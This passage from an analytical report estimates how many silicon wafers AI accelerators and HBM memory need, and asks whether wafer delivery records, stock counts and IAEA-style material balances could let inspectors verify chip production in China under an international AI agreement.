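Fabs also leave a narrow band around the rim unused, so 60 dies per wafer is a reasonable estimate. If half of the dies work, each wafer yields 30 processors, and a million processors take about 33,000 wafers. Many accelerators, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, join two large dies in one package, which doubles the number of wafers needed.

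| Share of dies that work | Wafers per million one-die processors | Wafers per million two-die accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56,000 | 111,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 | 67,000 |
| 70% | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| 90% | 19,000 | 37,000 |

The share of dies that work depends on the chip's design as well as the fab. Chip makers can raise the usable share by switching off a faulty section of a large processor and selling the rest. Smaller dies also help, because each defect spoils less silicon. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and the share of dies without a defect is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. If 50% of a fab's 800mm² dies worked, 71% of its 400mm² dies would. Building each processor from two of the smaller dies would therefore take about 29% fewer wafers for the same area of working silicon.

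### Memory and packaging

The processor dies are only a small part of the silicon in an accelerator. SUMCO's February 2025 slides show HBM as 8 to 12 layers of DRAM on top of a control chip, and each layer is a separate die. The next table estimates the wafers needed for a million accelerators, each with two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. The die sizes, yields and reuse of carriers are assumptions.

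| Part | Assumptions | Wafers per million accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | Two per accelerator, 60 per wafer, 50% usable | 67,000 |
| HBM memory dies | Eight stacks of 12, 500 per wafer, 60% usable | 320,000 |
| HBM control dies | Eight per accelerator, 500 per wafer, 80% usable | 20,000 |
| Interposers | One of 2,500mm², 15 per wafer, all usable | 67,000 |
| Carriers that support wafers during thinning | One for each memory, control and interposer wafer, used ten times | 41,000 |
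| Total | | about 514,000 |

HBM accounts for about two-thirds of the total. Using stacks of eight layers instead of 12 would cut the number of wafers needed for memory dies to 213,000. Some packages replace the full interposer with small silicon bridges, and some factories use glass carriers, so the packaging figures could be much lower.

Wafer deliveries could also rise without an increase in the number of chips. SUMCO's slides show designs that carry power through the back of a logic chip and need two or three bonded wafers instead of one. If accelerators adopted these designs, the same chips would need 133,000–200,000 processor wafers instead of 67,000.

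These wafers may go to different countries. A country that makes processors but buys its HBM and packaging abroad needs only 67,000 of them, while one that makes only HBM needs 340,000 and produces no AI processors.

### How small these numbers are

The table compares the wafers needed for a million processors or accelerators with three larger quantities. The figure for China's deliveries, about 3.5 million 300mm wafers a month, is the midpoint of the wide range estimated from imports and domestic sales. The figure for a month's stock assumes that fabs in China run at the capacity SEMI expects for 2026.

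| Compared with | One-die processors (33,000 wafers) | Two-die processors (67,000) | Two-die accelerators with memory and packaging (514,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's deliveries to China (about 43 million) | 0.08% | 0.16% | 1.2% |
| One month's stock at fabs in China (3.2 million) | 1.0% | 2.1% | 16% |
| SUMCO's estimate of the industry's surplus in 2023 (10 million) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% |

Fabs in China running at full capacity would start 33,000 wafers in under eight hours. Even if customs records were accurate to within 100,000 wafers a month, a verifier could miss 1.2 million wafers a year, enough to make the processor dies for 18 million two-die accelerators.

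Buying 67,000 bare wafers would also cost relatively little, about $6.4 million at 2025's average price. Leading-edge wafers cost more, but even at three times that price the whole batch would make up only 0.5% of China's $3.89 billion of imports under the customs heading for wafers.

### SUMCO's forecasts for AI wafers

SUMCO has tried to estimate how many wafers AI uses worldwide. In May 2024 its chairman, Hashimoto, put that year's consumption of leading-edge epitaxial wafers at 420,000–430,000 a month (SUMCO). He forecast 570,000–580,000 a month for 2025 and around 800,000 for 2027.

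He also showed a server forecast, which an analyst read as about 300,000 wafers a month for AI servers in 2024, including memory. Hashimoto said the forecast was "on an output basis", so it left out the wafers that chip makers lose to poor yields. If half of the dies failed, fabs would have to start 600,000 wafers to produce the equivalent of 300,000. He expected any such increase in wafer starts to be limited at first because chip makers were short of capacity.

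In November 2025 he estimated demand at around 500,000 wafers a month for logic chips at 5nm and below, and 200,000–250,000 for HBM (Alpha Spread). The logic figure is about an eighth below his forecast for 2025, but the forecast may still have been right, because SUMCO had also counted 7nm chips as leading-edge.

Hashimoto then gave a rough total of 600,000–700,000 wafers a month for the leading edge, although the two parts add up to 700,000–750,000. He was speaking off the cuff, and the difference hardly matters to an investor, but it is large for a verifier because 50,000 wafers a month would supply the processor dies for 9 million two-die accelerators a year.

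His HBM figure allows a rough check on how many leading-edge logic wafers become AI accelerators. With the assumptions in the table of parts, HBM dies for a million accelerators take 320,000 wafers. HBM demand of 200,000–250,000 wafers a month would therefore be enough for 7.5–9.4 million accelerators a year. Their processor dies would take 42,000–52,000 wafers a month, about a tenth of the 500,000 Hashimoto gave for 5nm and finer.

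The rest would go into phone, PC and ordinary server processors, networking chips and other chips. In August 2025 Hashimoto said servers accounted for the vast majority of logic wafers at 7nm and below (SUMCO). His statement is hard to reconcile with this estimate unless servers use very large numbers of other advanced chips, or accelerators at the time had much less memory than assumed here. In either case, the number of leading-edge wafers does not show how many AI processors were made.

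In February 2026, Hashimoto said DRAM for AI, a broader category than HBM, took 500,000–600,000 wafers a month and would take 1.5 million within three to four years, according to a transcript published by Stock Alarm. The first figure is over twice his HBM figure from three months earlier, probably because AI servers also use conventional DRAM. SUMCO expected total demand for 300mm wafers to approach 10 million a month by 2028.

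Other forecasts were higher still. At the November briefing, an analyst said OpenAI had talked of needing 900,000 DRAM wafers a month through its partnerships with Samsung and SK hynix. Hashimoto didn't dismiss the figure but said he had thought it "quite a large number". SUMCO did not accept the figure as given when it made its own forecast.

Growth in 2026 has probably been faster than he expected. In February he thought 300mm volumes would be flat or slightly up for the year, because makers of older logic chips planned to cut their purchases. After record shipments in the second quarter, SUMCO expected to reach full capacity by the fourth quarter (Quartr). There seems to be no newer public forecast that separates wafers for AI from the rest.

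AI demand is also becoming a less clear category. In November 2026 the chairman of SEMI's wafer group said AI-related demand had spread beyond logic and memory to power devices and photonics, which uses light to carry data (Evertiq). Wafers counted as AI demand may therefore include some used in a data centre's power supplies rather than in the chips that train models.

### Chip sales and silicon area

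AI chips make up a much larger share of the chip market by value than by silicon used. World chip sales in September 2026 were $172.58 billion, 146.8% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). The sales figure is a three-month average, so it covers the same July-to-September period as third-quarter wafer shipments, which rose only 13.4%.

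| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $209.8 billion | $517.7 billion | +147% |
| Wafer area shipped (MSI) | 3,313 | 3,756 | +13% |
| Chip sales per square inch shipped | $63 | $138 | +118% |

So most of the increase in sales came from higher revenue per square inch. Higher memory prices and a shift towards expensive AI chips would both raise it.

The months between a wafer's delivery and the sale of its chips don't explain the gap. Wafer shipments in the first quarter of 2026, when fabs may have received the silicon for many of these chips, were also only 13.1% higher than a year earlier. Sales also grew faster than wafer shipments from the second quarter to the third, rising 24.1% (Chen, 2026, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*) while wafer area rose 5.1%.

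Regional chip sales are no better a measure of national production. Sales in China rose by 124.9%, but they include imported chips and leave out chips that fabs in China sell abroad. That increase alongside a small rise in wafer deliveries would therefore give a verifier no reason to suspect hidden production.

### Would a doubling of Ascend output show?

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's best-known AI chips, and their production is a good test of the method. According to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next model, the Ascend 960, by three quarters and admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The company plans to put the 960 on sale in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026)), so it has good reason to expand production.

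Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend processors it makes. SMIC, which outsiders generally believe makes the dies, doesn't publish the capacity of its most advanced lines either. The next table therefore uses three assumed levels of output and shows how many more wafers a month Huawei's suppliers would need to double each. It assumes two 800mm² dies per processor. It also assumes a yield of 30%, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. The last two columns add memory and packaging at the rates used earlier, which may be too high for an Ascend.

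| Processors a year before doubling | Extra processor wafers a month | Share of deliveries to China | Extra wafers a month with memory and packaging | Share of deliveries to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 4,600 | 0.1% | 23,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 million | 9,300 | 0.3% | 47,000 | 1.3% |
| 2 million | 18,500 | 0.5% | 93,000 | 2.6% |

None of these increases would show in an estimate of China's deliveries that ranges from 2.0 million to 5.1 million wafers a month. Even if a verifier could detect a 5% rise, about 178,000 wafers a month, a doubling of Huawei's output would show in the processor wafers alone only if Huawei were already making 19 million processors a year. That is at least twice the number of accelerators implied by worldwide HBM demand in late 2025. If China also made all the memory and packaging for these processors, the additional wafers would lower the threshold to about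 4 million processors a year.

The Straits Times lists in-house memory among Huawei's advances. If Chinese fabs make that memory, the larger figures in the table apply. If Huawei instead uses HBM it bought abroad earlier, only the processor wafers count.

Other growth in China would easily hide the increase. The wafer maker NSIG alone added capacity for 150,000 300mm wafers a month in the first half of 2026, and doubling output from 1 million processors a year would take about 6% of that added capacity. Deliveries will probably keep rising in 2027, since Eswin has orders at higher prices that fix volumes for that year, according to the headline of a report on its results in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, *西安奕材三季报扭亏为盈！AI需求拉动12英寸硅片供需趋紧 涨价订单锁定2027年量价*.

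Huawei could also double its output without extra wafers if SMIC raised the yield from 30% to 60%, because each wafer would produce twice as many working dies. SMIC could also make AI processors on wafers it would otherwise have used for phone chips. Even perfect delivery records would not show either change.

### Watching one fab or one grade of wafer

Few fabs can make advanced processors, so a verifier who knew where they were could ask for those fabs' delivery records instead of using the national total. Suppose a fab uses 20,000 wafers a month, half of them for AI processors. If it doubled its AI output and kept everything else the same, it would use 30,000. That would raise the fab's wafer use by 50% but China's by only 0.3%, so the increase would be much easier to see in the fab's records.

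But a small fab needs only a small stock of wafers to hide the change. The next table shows the case where deliveries stay at 20,000 wafers a month and the fab takes the other 10,000 from its storeroom. Each processor again has two dies, and 30% of the dies work.

| Stock at the start | Wafers in stock | How long it can hide the doubling | Extra processors made |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month's use | 20,000 | Two months | 180,000 |
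| Two months' use | 40,000 | Four months | 360,000 |
| Six months' use | 120,000 | A year | 1.08 million |

Two months' stock would not look suspicious, since chip makers were aiming for about that much in 2024. Six months' stock would be unusual but not unheard of.

A stockpile of 120,000 wafers would also be easy to store. Shipping boxes for 300mm wafers normally hold 25, so the stockpile would fill 4,800 boxes, which might fit in a few shipping containers. Some of SUMCO's customers rented warehouses for their surplus wafers, so a search of the fab's storeroom might miss part of the stockpile. The wafers would cost about $12 million at 2025's average price.

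A fab could prepare for this by ordering an extra 10,000 wafers a month for a year. The verifier would see the increase if the records for that fab went back far enough. But the fab could instead get the wafers from an older plant owned by the same company, and the supplier's records would then show them going to the older plant.

Tracking wafer grade would help detect such transfers, because a leading-edge wafer delivered to an older plant would stand out. Hashimoto said in February 2026 that only two companies made leading-edge wafers, evidently meaning SUMCO and Shin-Etsu. In 2024 he had said that Chinese wafer makers were "not at all competitive" in this area. If that is still true, the two Japanese companies' records would cover nearly all leading-edge wafers that reach China.

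The verifier would need actual delivery records rather than contracts. Hashimoto explained that SUMCO's long-term agreements fixed only the total volume because nobody knew in advance how many leading-edge wafers customers would need. China's customs codes don't identify leading-edge wafers either, since they sort silicon wafers by diameter and thickness.

A fab might also do without the best wafers. Hashimoto said Chinese chip makers use wafers "regardless of yields" because the government tells them to. He was talking mainly about ordinary wafers, and he has an interest in disparaging Chinese competitors, so this is weak evidence that Chinese wafers would work for AI processors. But a fab might be able to accept a lower yield. If lower-quality wafers cut the yield from 30% to 20%, a million two-die processors would take 167,000 wafers instead of 111,000. A country with its own wafer industry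 could supply that many without imports.

The list of fabs to watch can also change. TSMC originally planned to make 12nm to 28nm chips at its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, but has switched to 3nm, according to Hashimoto. A verifier who classified the plant by its original purpose would leave it off the list.

As with a whole country, the limits are tighter over several years. In three years the fab in the example would receive 720,000 wafers. If it began with 120,000 wafers in stock, it could start at most 17% more wafers than it received, and if it began with 40,000, less than 6% more. A verifier could use these limits to rule out that the fab had doubled its total production for years, but not that it had produced extra for a few months.

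The limits on the number of processors are much looser. If the fab used a tenth of its 240,000 wafers a year for AI and 30% of the dies worked, it would make about 216,000 two-die processors. If it used them all for AI and 60% worked, it would make 4.3 million, twenty times as many from the same deliveries.

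## What would an inspector need besides delivery records?

To turn delivery records into a count of wafer starts, an inspector also needs figures for the fab's stock and its other uses of wafers. Proposals for verifying AI agreements contain little about either, but nuclear plant inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades.

### What the published proposals cover

Most proposals concentrate on finished AI chips and the machines that make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six include tracking chip production and three include inspecting fabs, but the comparison has no category for monitoring wafers or other materials.

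Besides watching purchases and suppliers' sales, Baker suggests installing instruments on chip-making machines to record output and monitors at a fab's exits to catch undeclared shipments. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest searching customs data for unusual movements of equipment or raw materials. They also think inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. That estimate would show the fab's capacity but not how many wafers it actually starts.

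*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes closest to proposing a count of wafers. The fab inspections it proposes include "inventory audits", but it doesn't specify what inspectors would audit. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of tracking raw materials and parts as medium, doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI, and leave the details to future work. Their doubt is reasonable for bare wafers, since phone chips are made from them too.

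*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists "Monitoring Key Materials" as one of eleven mechanisms. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers "key inputs" to chip production but leaves the monitoring methods to an annex, because it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip does. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a set of notes on a draft treaty, suggests starting with HBM, processor dies, packaging and the most advanced lithography machines. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a chain of custody for wafers that begins only after the fab has processed them.

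None of these proposals seems to explain how an inspector would count a fab's bare wafers or use its supply contracts.

### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The closest working model is nuclear material accountancy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses it to check that countries have not diverted uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. The plant's operator records everything that enters and leaves an area, and periodically measures what is there. Inspectors check both the records and the measurements, and then calculate:

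Material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts − removals) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount of material the plant should have according to its records. A positive result means material is missing, and a negative result means the plant has more than the book inventory.

Powders and liquids rarely balance exactly, because no measurement is perfect. The IAEA expects a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.3% for plants that make uranium fuel and 1% for plants that reprocess plutonium. Its inspectors usually treat a difference as significant if it exceeds two or three standard deviations. With a threshold of three, random error would cause a false alarm in about 0.3% of balances. For items that inspectors can count, the IAEA expects no difference, and any discrepancy calls for an investigation.

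### A balance for one fab

Bare wafers can be counted, so the stricter standard should apply to them. The next table shows a year's balance for a hypothetical fab that receives 20,000 wafers a month.

| | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, counted | 40,000 |
| Deliveries | +240,000 |
| Production starts in the fab's log | −204,000 |
| Test wafers and other uses | −34,000 |
| Wafers broken or rejected before the first step | −1,000 |
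| Stock according to the records | 41,000 |
| Closing stock, counted | 39,500 |
| Unaccounted for | 1,500 |

If 30% of the dies worked, 1,500 wafers would make 13,500 two-die AI processors. If an inspector had only delivery records, the fab could have used up its whole opening stock of wafers unnoticed, which is enough to make 360,000 of these processors.

With perfect logs and counts, an inspector could detect even one missing box of 25 wafers. A real fab will make some mistakes, such as logging a wafer twice. There seem to be no published error rates for fabs' wafer records, so the next table assumes 0.1% for a careful fab and uses the IAEA's 0.3% and 1% for comparison. Each error is a share of the year's deliveries, and the inspector investigates any apparent loss above three standard deviations. A true loss of that size would trigger an investigation only half the time, because errors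 in the other direction could hide it. For a 95% chance of an investigation, the true loss must be about 4.6 standard deviations.

| Typical error | Loss with a 50% chance of an alarm | Loss with a 95% chance of an alarm | Processors from the larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 720 wafers | 1,100 wafers | 10,000 |
| 0.3% | 2,200 wafers | 3,300 wafers | 30,000 |
| 1% | 7,200 wafers | 11,100 wafers | 100,000 |

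A fab could try to stay below the alarm level by taking a few wafers each year. The IAEA counters this by adding up the differences over successive periods. With a typical error of 0.3%, a loss of 1,000 wafers a year would be well below the annual alarm level. After five years, the losses would total 5,000, while the alarm level would have risen only to about 4,800. This assumes that each year's errors are independent, because a mistake that the fab repeated every year would not average out.

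False entries are a bigger problem than honest mistakes. If the fab diverted 3,400 wafers, enough for about 30,000 processors, and logged them as test wafers, its recorded test use would rise by 10% and the balance would close perfectly. The IAEA's glossary calls such entries "MUF tuners" (MUF is "material unaccounted for"). They are discards, losses or corrections that an operator can adjust to hide a diversion if nobody verifies them.

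### Which records an inspector could check

The table lists the records that would fill the gaps in delivery data.

| Record | Independent check | What rests on the fab's word |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Count at every storeroom and warehouse | That the list of warehouses is complete |
| Deliveries | Wafer makers' and customs records | Purchases from sellers outside the agreement |
| Contract schedules, deferrals and prepayments | The wafer makers' copies | Informal changes that both sides conceal |
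| Production starts | Counter or camera at the first machine | The whole log, if there is no counter |
| Breakage and scrap | Weight of the fragments, if the fab keeps them | How the wafers broke |
| Test wafers and other uses | Records of companies that reclaim or package wafers | Tests on wafers that never leave the fab |
| Closing stock | Count at short notice | Very little, apart from undeclared warehouses |

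Deliveries are the easiest to check because the buyer and the seller both record them. The IAEA likewise matches shipments with receipts and follows up on discrepancies. Even a false declaration can help inspectors, because it is hard to keep consistent with other people's paperwork. Baker cites Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought a large quantity of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. A fab that declared a delivery as test wafers would run a similar risk if the wafer maker had invoiced it for production wafers.

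Contracts can explain why deliveries have changed. Suppose a fab has agreed to buy 240,000 wafers a year and then defers 60,000 of this year's. An inspector with the contract and the deferral agreement would expect 180,000 wafers this year and the other 60,000 later. Without seeing the deferral agreement, the inspector could mistake the drop for a cut in production or a switch to a secret supplier.

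An inspector could also use prepayments to check the number of wafers delivered. If a wafer maker deducts $25 from a customer's prepayment for each wafer it delivers, delivering 240,000 wafers should reduce the balance by $6 million. A reduction of $6.5 million would suggest another 20,000 wafers, which the maker might have sent to a different address. The inspector would need the ledger for that customer, since the wafer maker's published total would not be enough.

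The inspector could check production starts by installing a counter at the first machine, which is one use for the instruments that Baker suggests. The counter would also help to detect wafers from an undeclared source, because it might record more starts than the fab's known supply allowed, making the balance negative. Without the counter, the fab could process those wafers and leave them out of its log, and both the log and the storeroom would look normal.

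Scrap is fairly easy to verify if the fab has to keep it, because the inspector can weigh it. The fragments of 1,000 broken 300mm wafers should weigh about 128 kilograms. Test wafers are harder to verify, because a fab can reuse, reclaim or discard them. The inspector could compare the fab's log with the reclaim company's invoices, but would still have to accept some of the fab's figures or watch the tests.

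The inspector also has to decide which fabs to count together. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge with an automatic track that moves wafers between them. An inspector who visited the fabs on different days could count the same boxes of wafers twice. Counting both fabs on the same day and keeping a single balance for them would prevent this.

### How much work a count would take

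At 25 wafers to a box, the example fab's 40,000 wafers fill 1,600 boxes. Counting boxes is simple, but some might be empty, and opening them to check could contaminate the wafers. Inspectors can weigh the closed boxes instead, since a full box holds 3.2 kilograms of silicon and each missing wafer makes it 128 grams lighter. According to Baker, IAEA inspectors use equally simple methods, such as tipping cans of nuclear material to test their weight.

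The inspector wouldn't need to weigh every box. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of items to check is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of boxes in the store, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of boxes that the fab must have tampered with. To remove 1,000 wafers, it would have to empty at least 40 boxes. For a 5% chance of missing all of them:

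1,600 × (1 − 0.05^(1/40)) = 116 boxes

Taking one wafer from each of 1,000 boxes would be even easier to catch. The inspector would need to weigh only five boxes if the scales could reliably detect one missing wafer.

At five minutes a box, two inspectors could weigh 116 boxes in about five hours. That is little work compared with some arms control inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union sent teams of 30 people to live near each other's missile factories and monitor them.

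Weighing the boxes, however, would not detect whether a fab had replaced leading-edge wafers with cheap test wafers of the same size. The inspector would have to open a few boxes or rely on the wafer maker's tamper-evident seals. On later visits, the inspector would not have to recheck boxes whose seals were still intact.

### Wafers bought before the agreement

A government could get around all these checks by hiding wafers before the first count. If it didn't declare a warehouse holding the six-month stockpile from the earlier example, the balances at declared fabs would never include those 120,000 wafers, which are enough for about a million processors.

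Past delivery records would help only a little. An inspector could compare three years of deliveries with the fab's past starts and present stock. But if the share of wafers used for tests is uncertain by five percentage points, a fab that received 720,000 wafers could have hidden 36,000 of them. For all of China, at about 43 million wafers a year, the same uncertainty over three years would be about 6.5 million wafers, enough for 58 million processors. Old records therefore couldn't rule out a national stockpile.

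A hidden stockpile eventually runs out. If inspectors account for all new deliveries, 120,000 hidden wafers add an average of only 1,000 starts a month over a ten-year agreement. That average is reassuring if the agreement is meant to limit the total number of chips over a decade, but much less so if a million extra processors in the first year would be dangerous.

The stockpile is also useless without a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that secret fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because they would have to be too large and complex, and expect this to hold in the coming years. They think secret fabs could become feasible if dangerous AI systems needed less computing power. Shavit suggests that countries could detect each other's new fabs by monitoring the supply of lithography equipment. For now, hidden wafers would be most useful at a declared fab, where a counter at the first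 machine could detect them, so such a counter may help an inspector more than searching for warehouses.

Experience with nuclear inspections suggests that wafer inspectors should look beyond delivery records. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But those safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants. The IAEA has investigated sites in four states that turned out to be undeclared facilities, and in three of those states it learned of the sites mainly from intelligence agencies. It later gained wider powers in many countries, including the power to inspect nearly any location. Wafer inspectors would probably need similar tips and powers to find a hidden warehouse.

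### Would chip makers open their records?

The end of the SICAS survey shows how reluctant chip makers are to share production figures. An inspector would ask for more detail than SICAS did, but would not have to publish it. A treaty could require inspectors to keep each fab's figures secret and report only whether its wafers were all accounted for.

The bare-wafer balance requires the number of wafer starts but not the number of working chips. An inspector with both numbers could calculate the fab's yield, which chip makers guard closely. An agreement that also tracked finished chips might therefore have to assign the two counts to separate teams. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting inspectors' access to protect trade secrets. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors can do their job without seeing much of the valuable research behind the equipment, but says it is unclear whether AI inspectors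 could do the same.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Wafers are easier to account for than uranium powder, but an accurate account of them is less useful. Obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, according to Baker, so a state that can't divert any is far from having a bomb. By contrast, bare wafers are cheap, and the difficult steps in making an AI chip come after the wafers reach the fab.

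Missing nuclear material is also easier to find than missing silicon wafers. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and enrichment plants release distinctive particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, whereas stored wafers give off nothing comparable.

The most serious difference is that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a wafer balance would not show whether a fab had switched from phone chips to AI processors. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI chips are easy to recognize by their large amount of HBM and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. An inspector inside the fab would have to rely on the circuits, because HBM is added only during packaging.

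Nuclear accounting also has a gap at the start of the supply chain that a wafer agreement would need to avoid. Baker notes that the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards don't require accounts from uranium mines and mills. A wafer agreement would have a similar gap if it counted wafers at fabs and borders but not at a country's own wafer makers, which could then supply a secret site directly. In China, inspectors would need to check how many wafers NSIG, Eswin and their competitors each make, as well as how many they report selling.
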